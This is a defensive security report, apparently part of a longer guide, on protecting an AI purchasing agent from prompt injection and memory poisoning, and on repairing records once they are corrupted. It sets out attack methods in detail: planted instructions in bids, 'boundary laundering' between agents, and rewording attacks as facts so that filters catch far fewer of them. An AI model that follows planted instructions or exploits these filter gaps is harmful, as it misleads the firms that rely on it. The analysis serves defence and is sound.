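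The awareness requirement in Article 14 is modest. Under it, a company does not have to measure how often its reviewers accept wrong advice, or show that awareness has changed what they do. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it contained errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the law places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, decides how much time reviewers get and what happens if they disagree with the agent. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator who suspected automation bias would need some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier propose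 that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate checks protect better than two signatures on the same summary, but they still fail if both people rely on the same false record.

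These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because of what its preamble describes as delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

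The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent would probably fall outside Article 14, because choosing a foundry is not among the high-risk uses that National Law Review lists. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranked the manufacturer's job applicants. A separate duty on AI literacy applies to all AI systems, including the purchasing agent. The 2026 regulation relaxed this duty, so companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The 20-hour course that the doctors took would presumably satisfy the relaxed duty.

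## Limiting what a compromised agent can do and record

Reviewers at the pump manufacturer will accept some bad advice, so the firm also has to limit what its purchasing agent can do and what it can save. Available safeguards prevent forbidden actions fairly well but are much worse at keeping out false statements that look like ordinary business information, and most make the agent less useful.

### Narrow permissions

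If the purchasing agent has no permission to delete orders, text in a quotation cannot make it delete them. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so an attacker cannot get around it by persuading the model.

An attacker can misuse even carefully chosen tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which an attacker can use to leak confidential data in a plausible message. The purchasing agent has to write to suppliers, so the manufacturer can't take away its email account. The manufacturer could restrict the recipients to approved suppliers, but one of them might trick the agent into revealing a competitor's prices. The limit of 2,000 euros per order still allows ten orders of 1,900 euros each, together costing 19,000 euros, so the ordering system should also limit the weekly total.

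When the firm removes a permission from the agent, its staff have to take back some work. If the agent can no longer update supplier records, an employee has to type in every new address. Narrow permissions also do little to protect decision support, where the agent's job is to recommend a supplier.

### Approval of irreversible actions

An order for castings may be impossible to cancel once the foundry has started work. The manufacturer can let the agent prepare the order and have the ordering system hold it until a person approves it. This stops a harmful order only if the approver notices something wrong. The system should therefore show them the exact order and the supplier's original quotation, since a compromised agent could write a misleading summary of both.

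*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured how much combining enforced permissions with human approval reduces an agent's usefulness. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks that tests how well agents do their work and how often planted instructions divert them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers simulated the approval, so the figure excludes the time a real manager would take to answer. A manager who received forty requests a day would probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve approval for the few actions that are hard to undo.

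### Filters that look for instructions

A filter inspects text before the agent uses it and blocks or removes suspected instructions. Dash and colleagues tested whether four filters designed for prompt injection would also catch six kinds of attempt to poison an agent's memory. The *strong-signal* attacks contained recognisable patterns, such as a request to remember something or a claim repeated several times. The *weak-signal* attacks looked like ordinary content and consisted of plausible false facts, false records of past successes and harmful steps in a procedure.

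| Filter | All attempts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

If the purchasing agent read 200 harmless documents a day, PromptArmor would flag about two of them and DataFilter more than a hundred. Staff could check two documents a day, but they would soon switch off a filter that stopped half of the documents.

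PromptArmor's overall rate of 67.67 percent depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If a supplier used only disguised attacks, the rate would be 42.5 percent. Even that may be too high for a false delivery time, because some of the disguised attacks in the test contained other warning signs, such as advice to re-enter a password at an unfamiliar web address.

Training the filters on memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. PIGuard's detection rate for weak-signal attacks rose to 46.66 percent, but it caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks and flagged 5.33 percent of harmless texts. An adapted version of PromptArmor did slightly worse than the original.

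*When Agents Remember Too Much* found an even larger gap with its own attacks. PromptArmor caught 85 percent of those written as commands, but only 6 percent when the researchers reworded them as information or polite requests. One polite version was an email that introduced a new colleague, who handled records, and asked the reader to include her when sending out contracts. DataFilter caught none of the attacks in either form.

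A filter that looks for commands can't judge whether a statement is true. "The foundry delivers in three weeks" and "the foundry delivers in six weeks" have the same grammar, and neither tells the agent to do anything. More training could help the filter recognise more kinds of suspicious wording, but to tell which statement is false it would need a reliable source to compare them with, such as the foundry's current production schedule.

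### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Developers can also design an agent so that a planted instruction has little effect even if a model obeys it. The best-known design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent to rank this month's castings bids. The *privileged* model receives her request but not the bids. It writes a short program that fetches the bids, has the *quarantined* model extract the prices and delivery times, calculates the scores and shows her the ranking. The quarantined model has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the firm's rules.

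If a bid contains an instruction to email a competitor's prices to someone, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can't send email. The program has no step for sending email either, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the bid.

#### The newest evaluation

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems where one agent delegates work to others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*). They adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately.

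The remaining attacks all succeeded because an agent's privileged model treated a message from another agent as its user's request, even though the message contained untrusted text. The researchers also demonstrated this in a small example. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database, and it ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into a message to a notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request, so the agent sent the summary to an outside email address as well as to Julie.

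Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source is vulnerable to it for some request. No attack succeeded against their extended version, multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels and stops an agent from putting tool results into the instructions.

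GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have brought no measurable security gain in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. CaMeL still has an advantage against such attacks, because its limits on actions don't depend on a model recognising them.

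Those limits depend on correct labels, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that the labels can be wrong. Suppose a program starts with "order from supplier A" and changes the order only if a bid meets some condition. If the condition fails, the interpreter may still label the choice as trusted, even though it depended on the text of the bid. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

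#### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Most failures occurred because the program was finalised before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary purchasing agent that receives an unreadable quotation can ask the supplier for another copy, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already includes that step.

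These experiments left out CaMeL's optional security rules, which can also block harmless work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with rules and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the model's program didn't do what the user wanted, and the rules blocked most of the rest. A stronger model would probably write better programs, but an administrator would still have to decide which harmless tasks to allow.

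Another weakness of the rules is that CaMeL checks each tool call separately. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with an agent that disconnects suspicious computers from a network. They wrote seven unsafe plans, including one that disconnected a computer without asking for approval and one that opened an incident ticket but never resolved it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of the seven. Their extension, CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before the agent starts, caught all seven.

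The researchers chose these plans to expose the weakness, so the scores don't show how often the weakness would matter. The approval rule checks only that the plan requests approval before disconnecting a computer, so the approval tool must still stop the plan if nobody approves.

#### Why a correct procedure can produce a false summary

CaMeL is better at limiting actions than at keeping summaries accurate, because an agent can produce a false summary without taking a forbidden action. If the manufacturer's delivery record wrongly lists six weeks, the buyer gets the wrong ranking even though the quarantined model copies the figure correctly, the interpreter labels its source correctly, and the program calculates the ranking correctly.

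A planted instruction can also make the quarantined model report a figure that isn't in the document. If the manufacturer forbade the agent to use untrusted values, the agent would have no bids to rank, because all bids come from outside.

False values can also influence actions. If the program orders gaskets from the cheapest supplier, a false price can change which supplier gets the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*, and they don't count it as a breach because the program already allowed every possible order.

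The fixed program can even introduce errors. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent that couldn't find the requested data returned data for a different machine or period, and the program that called it continued without detecting the mismatch. At the manufacturer, last year's delivery time could enter this year's ranking in the same way.

### Rules on what may enter memory

An agent can't be misled by a note it never saved. Dash and colleagues recommend replacing vague instructions, such as "save important facts", with precise limits on what an agent may store. The pump manufacturer could let its agent save delivery times and contact details but no procedures. The manufacturer would then have to explain its preferred way of comparing bids each time, or put it in the system prompt.

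*When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a defence called AM-Sentry, which checks notes when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. In the loosest version of the first check, a language model decides only whether a note might be useful. In the strictest, the model fills in a seven-point checklist, and a second model looks for signs that the note has manipulated the first model. The check at retrieval removes notes that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It also removes instructions, unless they come from a trusted source.

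The researchers tested five memory systems with four models, delivering the attacks through emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, the agents saved about 98 percent of the planted content, and it later changed their behaviour about 60 percent of the time. Under the strictest saving rules, three of the models let an average of 15 percent of politely worded attacks into memory. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, struggled with the checklist and let in 77 percent. When the check at retrieval was added, fewer than 12 percent of attacks succeeded with the three stronger models, and 20 percent with Llama.

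The agents' usefulness fell only slightly. The researchers asked them about a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, and scored their answers against correct ones from 0 to 1. With A-Mem, the memory system the researchers describe most fully, scores usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings. Scores fell more with ExpeL, which stores records of past attempts, as the rules tightened.

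The trade-off looks good, but a supplier who knows the rules could do better than these attackers, who didn't. The middle version shows how. It saves a note only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6, where

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted one.

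| Content of the email | Vulnerability | Passes this check? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an untrusted sender | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | No |
| Instruction from a client | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Delivery time from an untrusted sender | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | Yes |

A statement of fact always has a vulnerability of zero, whoever sent it. If the model rates the delivery time as essential but completely unreliable, its usefulness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the agent saves it.

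The strictest version is better because it rejects any note that the model rates as potentially harmful. But if the model rates a note about a delivery time as harmless, the note can still pass even when its source is untrusted and there is no way to verify it. The researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and better ones might close some of these gaps. They can't close all of them, because the judging model often has no more information about the foundry than the agent does.

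### Provenance labels

Dash and colleagues propose labelling each note with its source (its provenance) when the agent saves it, so that the software can later give less weight to notes from untrusted sources or exclude them. The manufacturer could then accept a statement such as "the foundry delivers in six weeks" only from that foundry or from the manufacturer's own delivery records, which would keep a competitor's claim about the foundry out of the ranking.

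Source labels don't help when the false statement comes from a source with the authority to make it. A foundry can exaggerate its own speed, and the clerk's false delivery record would carry the manufacturer's name. Ordinary software should write the labels, because a model that loses track of its sources would write them incorrectly.

Labels also become less useful as information accumulates. In CaMeLoT, a value calculated from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. This rule is cautious, but it would mark a ranking of ten bids as untrusted even if only one bid was. A buyer who sees the same warning on every ranking will learn to ignore it. A list of the documents behind each figure would help her more, though she would need time to open them.

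### Version control of system prompts

Version control keeps every version of a text and records who made each change and when. If the manufacturer also requires a second person to approve changes to the system prompt, an employee can't quietly move four points of weight from reliability to delivery. The firm can restore an earlier version within minutes. The main drawback is a delay when someone needs to change the prompt urgently, but the agent remains almost as useful.

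The history protects the agent only if the agent uses the approved version of its prompt. CodeWall claimed that it could have rewritten McKinsey's prompts directly in the live database, and an approval procedure outside the database wouldn't have stopped that. The manufacturer's software should therefore compare the prompt's checksum with the approved version's before each session, and neither the agent nor its ordinary users should be able to change either checksum.

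Other texts need the same protection. CaMeL's privileged model trusts its tool descriptions, so someone who edits one could change the plan without touching the system prompt. The notes that Hermes adds to its system prompt are also exposed, because they wouldn't appear in a history of the operator's own text. Version control can't help if the second person approves a bad change, which is quite possible when the change is a shift of four points.

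### Official and professional guidance

OWASP (2025), a community that publishes free guidance on software security, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 with input from more than 100 specialists. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces entries including memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. According to the security company Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, OWASP's list also introduces *least agency*, the principle of giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes further than narrow permissions, since the purchasing agent needs access to every bid to answer questions about them but may not need to choose a winner.

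The guidance from the six national cyber agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, focuses more on how organisations introduce agents. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises its advice as building in security controls from the start and deploying agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the advice more strictly, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that reading, the purchasing agent could order gaskets but should probably have no part in a large castings contract.

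The agencies also want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency, as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. Reversibility is a sensible test for orders and deletions but a poor one for advice. Advice passes the test because a buyer can reject it, but a contract she signs because of it may bind the firm for years. OWASP's list is a better starting point for an organisation that uses agents mainly as advisers, because it includes memory poisoning and misplaced trust as separate risks.

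### The purchasing agent with its safeguards

The table shows how these measures would affect attacks on the purchasing agent if the manufacturer adopted all of them and the software worked as intended.

| Attack | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A quotation tells the agent to order from an unknown firm | The ordering system refuses because the firm isn't an approved supplier |
| A quotation asks for a competitor's prices | CaMeL's rules block the email because the recipient may not read those prices |
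| An employee changes the weights in the system prompt | The change waits for a second person, who may or may not see the problem |
| A supplier gives a false delivery time for a competitor | The agent ignores it because of its source |
| A supplier exaggerates its own reliability | The agent uses the claim |
| A clerk enters a false delivery time | The agent uses it as the firm's own information |
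| A clerk files a true but one-sided report | The agent uses it, and no fact-check would find an error |

Most of the remaining risk comes from plausible false statements by people with the authority to make them. A filter would reduce this risk only moderately. In the earlier estimate for Hermes, one attempt to plant a false delivery time led to about eight corrupted decisions. If a filter caught 42.5 percent of such attempts, the expected number would fall to about five (8.15 × 0.575 = 4.7). A supplier who tried three times would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one note past the filter, assuming each attempt had an independent chance of being caught.

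The manufacturer could reduce the risk further by checking the facts that decide close rankings. If supplier A leads by 80 points to 79, the software can warn the buyer that a small change in one score would reverse the ranking. She can then phone the foundry to check its delivery time, using a number the firm already had rather than one from the agent. To check a supplier's claims about its own reliability, she would need the firm's past inspection results or another customer's opinion. These checks might take an hour per contract, which is practical for castings but not for every box of gaskets.

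## Finding the corruption and repairing the record

Buyers at the pump manufacturer will miss some false statements even if they check close rankings by phone, and the agent may rely on one for months before anyone notices. The firm then has to work out how far the false statement has spread and correct it without losing true information.

### What each harm leaves behind

| Sign | Where staff might see it | Innocent explanation |
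|---|---|---|
| An operation fails | Missing orders, refused logins | A technical fault |
| A record has changed | The edit history, or a mismatch with the original document | A correction or typing error |
| The agent has a memory nobody can explain | Its list of saved notes | The agent saved it during routine work |
| An answer has no citation, or a dead link | The answer itself | Someone moved or deleted the file |
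| Recommendations drift | A tally of past rankings | One supplier has improved |

Drift in an agent's recommendations is much harder to notice than a failed operation that stops people's work, because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. Suppose a foundry usually wins four in ten castings contracts, then wins seven of the next ten. If nothing has changed, the chance of it winning at least seven is about 5 percent. A manufacturer that flags results this unusual across twenty suppliers should therefore expect about one false alarm each time it checks.

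A more sensitive test is to keep the bids from a few old castings contracts and have a copy of the agent rank them every month. If the model, system prompt and bids are the same but the ranking changes repeatedly, the cause is probably in the agent's memory or documents.

### Microsoft's search for suspicious links

Microsoft published three searches that run in its Defender security software and look for the links that companies use to plant favourable notes in AI assistants. One covers emails, another covers Teams messages, and the third covers clicks that the Safe Links feature has recorded.

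Each search finds links to assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. It extracts the text the link would place in the assistant's input box, and keeps the link if that text contains a word such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative" or "cite". The searches cover one week of events, and staff can extend them to 30 days.

Security staff should probably start with the users who clicked the link, since an unopened email has done no harm. A click doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so they then need to check those users' stored memories. Microsoft advises users to delete entries they don't remember creating. An organisation should copy each entry before deleting it, because it may be the only evidence of what the link planted.

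The searches will miss requests that avoid the listed words. They will also miss a buyer who clicked in spring if nobody searches until autumn. The email and Teams searches don't cover buttons on websites, but Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to browser history and to web proxy logs, which record the pages that staff visit. None of these searches would find a false delivery time in an ordinary quotation.

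### How many decisions to audit

An organisation can also look for corruption by checking a random sample of decisions. If a share *p* of decisions is corrupted and reviewers recognise a share *r* of the corrupted ones they see, the chance of finding at least one in *n* audits is

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ

Suppose 2 percent of decisions are corrupted and reviewers recognise every corrupted one they audit. An audit of one randomly chosen decision then has a 98 percent chance of finding nothing, and 149 such audits have a 4.9 percent chance (0.98¹⁴⁹) of all finding nothing. The manufacturer therefore needs 149 audits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one corrupted decision. It needs 299 if reviewers recognise only half of the corrupted decisions they audit, and 1,497 if they recognise one in ten.

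The recognition rate depends largely on which sources reviewers check. A reviewer who compares a ranking with the supplier review on the shared drive will find six weeks in both and pass it, while one who phones the foundry will catch the error. If checking by phone takes an hour per decision, 149 audits would occupy one employee for nearly four weeks.

Auditors may need a much smaller sample if they focus on large or close decisions. An attacker has more reason to interfere with a large contract, and a small change can reverse a ranking only if it is close. Suppose the manufacturer makes 1,000 decisions a year, 20 of them corrupted, and 10 of those 20 are among the 100 largest or closest. The corruption rate in that group is 10 percent, so 29 audits would be enough if reviewers recognised every corrupted decision, or 59 if they recognised half.

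The assumption that corrupted decisions are concentrated in that group could be wrong. A false delivery time of six weeks might push the best foundry so far down the ranking that the choice no longer looks close. An attacker who knows the rule can also stick to mid-sized contracts. The manufacturer should therefore choose some audits at random, even if it targets most of them.

### Stop the writing and keep the evidence

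Once someone finds a false entry, the manufacturer should stop the agent from saving notes or filing documents. Otherwise the agent could copy the false figure into new places while staff are removing it from old ones. The manufacturer should also stop using the suspect material. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing agents' memories that withdraws every affected item before repairing any. Skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time, but all the affected items stayed in use until the repair was complete.

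Before deleting anything, staff should preserve the agent's memory with its edit history, the passages it retrieved for each answer, its tool calls, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and organisations using agents keep complete records of what goes into and out of the model and the software around it. They report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A manufacturer that relied on a supplier's 30-day logs could not check in October what its agent had read in March. Keeping records for longer has a drawback, because they contain confidential prices and personal data.

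Deleted text sometimes survives by accident. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that version 2.2.1 of the memory software mem0 wrote the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. That is bad for privacy, but it may help an investigator recover what was deleted.

### Find the first false entry

By finding the first false entry, the manufacturer can learn which decisions were made before it and are therefore safe, and possibly who made the entry. Investigators can look for it by working backwards from the harm. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule. The audit starts with the deletion, finds the same command in a memory the agent had retrieved, and traces that memory to the outside text it came from. "Six weeks" is harder to trace than a distinctive command because the same words will appear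 in dozens of honest documents.

For document stores, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a system that starts from a wrong answer and retrieves the texts most likely to be responsible. It picks out the poisoned ones and repeats the search until none remain among the top results, because removing one batch of false texts can bring others to the top.

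#### Replaying a decision without one memory

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, look for guilty memories by replaying a harmful event. They remove one memory at a time, run the agent again and calculate

influence = harm in the original run − harm without the memory

In one test, a shopping agent looking for a toothbrush bought a product the attacker had chosen. To measure how much a memory influenced that choice, the researchers remove it and run the agent again. The original run scores 1. If the agent doesn't buy the product in the new run, that run scores 0, and the memory's influence is the difference, 1. The researchers combine this with a second score for how much the memory contradicts others on similar subjects, then delete the memories with the highest combined scores.

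They tested this on shopping and question answering with three models. Poisoned memories made up 15 to 20 percent of the store. Before the audit, attacks succeeded 50 to 83 percent of the time. After it, none succeeded in five of the six combinations of task and model. In the sixth, DeepSeek on question answering, 10 percent still succeeded, although another of the paper's tables gives zero for the same setting. Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference. Using only one of the two scores left success rates of 28 to 50 percent.

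The method failed when about a quarter of the memories were poisoned, with attacks succeeding 40 to 87 percent of the time even after the audit. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one false memory has little effect when others support the same answer, and that false memories no longer look unusual when they agree with each other.

Just three false documents could cause this problem at the pump manufacturer. The supplier review, production schedule and bid comparison all give the figure as six weeks, so removing any one of them may leave the ranking unchanged and make that document look harmless. Investigators should remove every mention of six weeks together and check whether the ranking changes.

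They would still have to find out whether the figure is false. The researchers could detect harmful runs automatically because they knew what the attacker wanted. A true delivery time can change a ranking just as much as a false one, so someone has to phone the foundry to check the figure.

### Trace what came from it

The clerk deleted her false delivery record in June, but the agent had already used it in other documents, and it later relied on those documents. Suppose the agent also saved a note after comparing bids in July, and the manufacturer discovers the error in September. The manufacturer can't fix the error by deleting the original entry, because the clerk has already deleted it.

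| Item | Probable source of "six weeks" | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery record | The clerk | Recover a copy as evidence |
| Supplier review | Delivery record | Correct the time and the assessment |
| Production schedule | Delivery record or supplier review | Recalculate the dates |
| Bid comparison | Supplier review or production schedule | Rank the bids again |
| Agent's note | Bid comparison | Replace it with one based on the foundry's quotation |
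| Castings contract | Bid comparison | Reopen the decision |

Replacing the number everywhere would not complete the repair, because the review may also describe the foundry as too slow for urgent work without mentioning six weeks. A search for the number would miss that sentence.

Experiments with agents have produced the same problem. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that turns records of past work into reusable skills, and gave it records that contained harmful actions. The agent selected a harmful skill in 10 of 25 tasks. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still did so in 8 of those 10. The test was small and used one model. The researchers also did not carry out the harmful actions, and counted an attack as successful if automatic checks flagged the selected skill as harmful.

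Zhao and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale, using deletions, corrections and software changes instead of attacks. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items in use after the change. At least 92 percent of the agents' later actions used outdated information.

Their own method links each new item to the items the software used to produce it. When a source turns out to be wrong, the method follows these links, withdraws everything derived from the source, and rebuilds what it can from valid material. An item returns to use only after passing a set of checks. With complete links, no affected items remained in use, which follows from the design. Losing 1 percent of the links left 17.7 percent of affected items in use, and losing 5 percent left 61.8 percent, because a missing link near the start of a chain hides everything after it.

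The software restored more items after a source was corrected than after it was deleted. Of the items it could in principle repair, it restored 45.1 percent after a correction and 22.4 percent after a deletion in one set of tasks, and 33.1 and 5.1 percent in the other. The manufacturer should therefore enter the correct delivery time as well as withdraw the false one, because the review and schedule need a figure.

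Even a small memory contains a lot to trace. In a test on long conversations, *Forget the Lineage* counted 967 memories that a model had derived from 2,795 messages. Purchasing staff could not check that many by hand every time they found an error. Software can't trace every copy either. The production planner may have pasted the figure into a private spreadsheet, for example.

### Restore a clean version

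The manufacturer can either remove just the false notes or return the whole memory to an earlier date. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes software for the second approach. The software adds every change to a log it never overwrites and saves numbered versions of the complete memory. If a user asks to undo something, it finds a suitable version and makes the agent read only from that. Going back to February would remove the false delivery time, but also every true fact the agent had learned since then.

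Selective repair avoids this loss but is less certain. *MemSecBench* gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the end date and could later send money to an obsolete account. A good repair removes the outdated procedure and keeps the supplier's other preferences.

The benchmark tested this on 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The researchers planted a harmful memory, then asked the agent in general terms to clean up, without identifying the memory. They counted a repair as successful only if the harmful content was gone or neutralised and all the necessary true memories remained. Agents succeeded in 56.1 percent of poisoned cases. The choice of memory system made a difference of up to 41.3 percentage points, so it would be worth testing repair before buying one. A manufacturer that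 knew which note was false could probably do better than 56 percent.

Software can reduce the risk of deleting the wrong thing. *memorywire* (2026) includes a recovery tool that can preview its changes, and by default staff can restore what it deletes. The tool removes memories from untrusted sources and sets aside those from trusted sources that look like instructions. It would keep a false delivery time from the clerk, because that comes from a trusted source and looks like a fact.

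Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. In an example in *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers $500 to Bob. The software then returns the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent pays him again with a new reference number. The bank accepts the second payment as a separate transaction, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. The purchasing agent could similarly order the same gaskets twice. Before turning the agent back on, staff should compare its restored memory with the records in the ordering system.

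*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that records a compensating action for each outside change, such as a cancellation for an order. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. A foundry, for example, may refuse to cancel castings it has already made.

Old information can also remain on the computer that runs the model, because the software keeps intermediate results to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of seven model families in which leftovers from an abandoned conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, so someone reading only the request would not have found the cause of the change.

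Few systems can undo an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered rollback of outside actions such as payments.

### Reopen the decisions

The manufacturer should list every decision the agent informed between the first false entry and the repair, then select those for which the foundry's delivery time was relevant. If 60 remain, it has to check them all, even if the false figure influenced only 13, because it doesn't know in advance which ones. Logs of retrieved passages and notes would shorten the list considerably.

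For each decision, someone who didn't approve the original choice should rank the bids again using three weeks, ideally without seeing the agent's first ranking. If the same supplier wins, the decision can stand. If another wins, the firm has to consider the cost of changing supplier. It might cancel an order that hasn't started, but keep a two-year contract until renewal and then invite new bids.

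The manufacturer should tell the buyers and planners who used the figure what was wrong, when the error began, and which documents contained it. Those people can then check spreadsheets and emails that no tracing software covers. A general warning about unreliable AI output would be much less useful. The manufacturer should also tell the foundry, which lost business because of the error and can confirm its own delivery times.

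The agent can start saving notes again once it gives the right answer to several differently worded questions about castings. Staff should repeat the test after a few weeks, in case a copy they missed has come back into use.

### What incident reports leave out

There seem to be hardly any public accounts of an organisation repairing its records after someone planted false information in them. PocketOS reconstructed its lost bookings from payment histories and emails, but they had been deleted by accident and everyone noticed the loss. The methods of Tan, Zhao and their colleagues worked on test data, and nobody has published a trial of them in a company that had been attacked.

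Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The OECD's entry on the links that Microsoft found lists the industries involved and the kinds of harm, but doesn't identify any decisions based on corrupted advice or describe any repair. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which usually leave out activity logs, system details and information about tools.

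EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, let researchers extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices didn't explain how and why the model had complied, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was adequate.

Ezell and colleagues want reports to identify the exact versions of the model and system, describe the tools, and include relevant parts of the activity logs with personal details removed. For planted false information, a useful report would also need to record:

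- the false statement, its first appearance and its discovery;
- the notes and documents derived from it, and how investigators found them;
- the true information lost during the repair;
- the number of decisions reopened and the number changed;
- any reappearance of the false statement after the repair.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that every incident-reporting framework it examined calls for a timeline, but that they differ on whether a report should explain the cause or only flag the incident for investigation. The European Commission asks for a likely cause at first and the definitive cause in a final report. This suits memory poisoning, because a firm that finds a false delivery time in September may need weeks to trace it to a record from March. How a report should express uncertainty about dates is still an open question.
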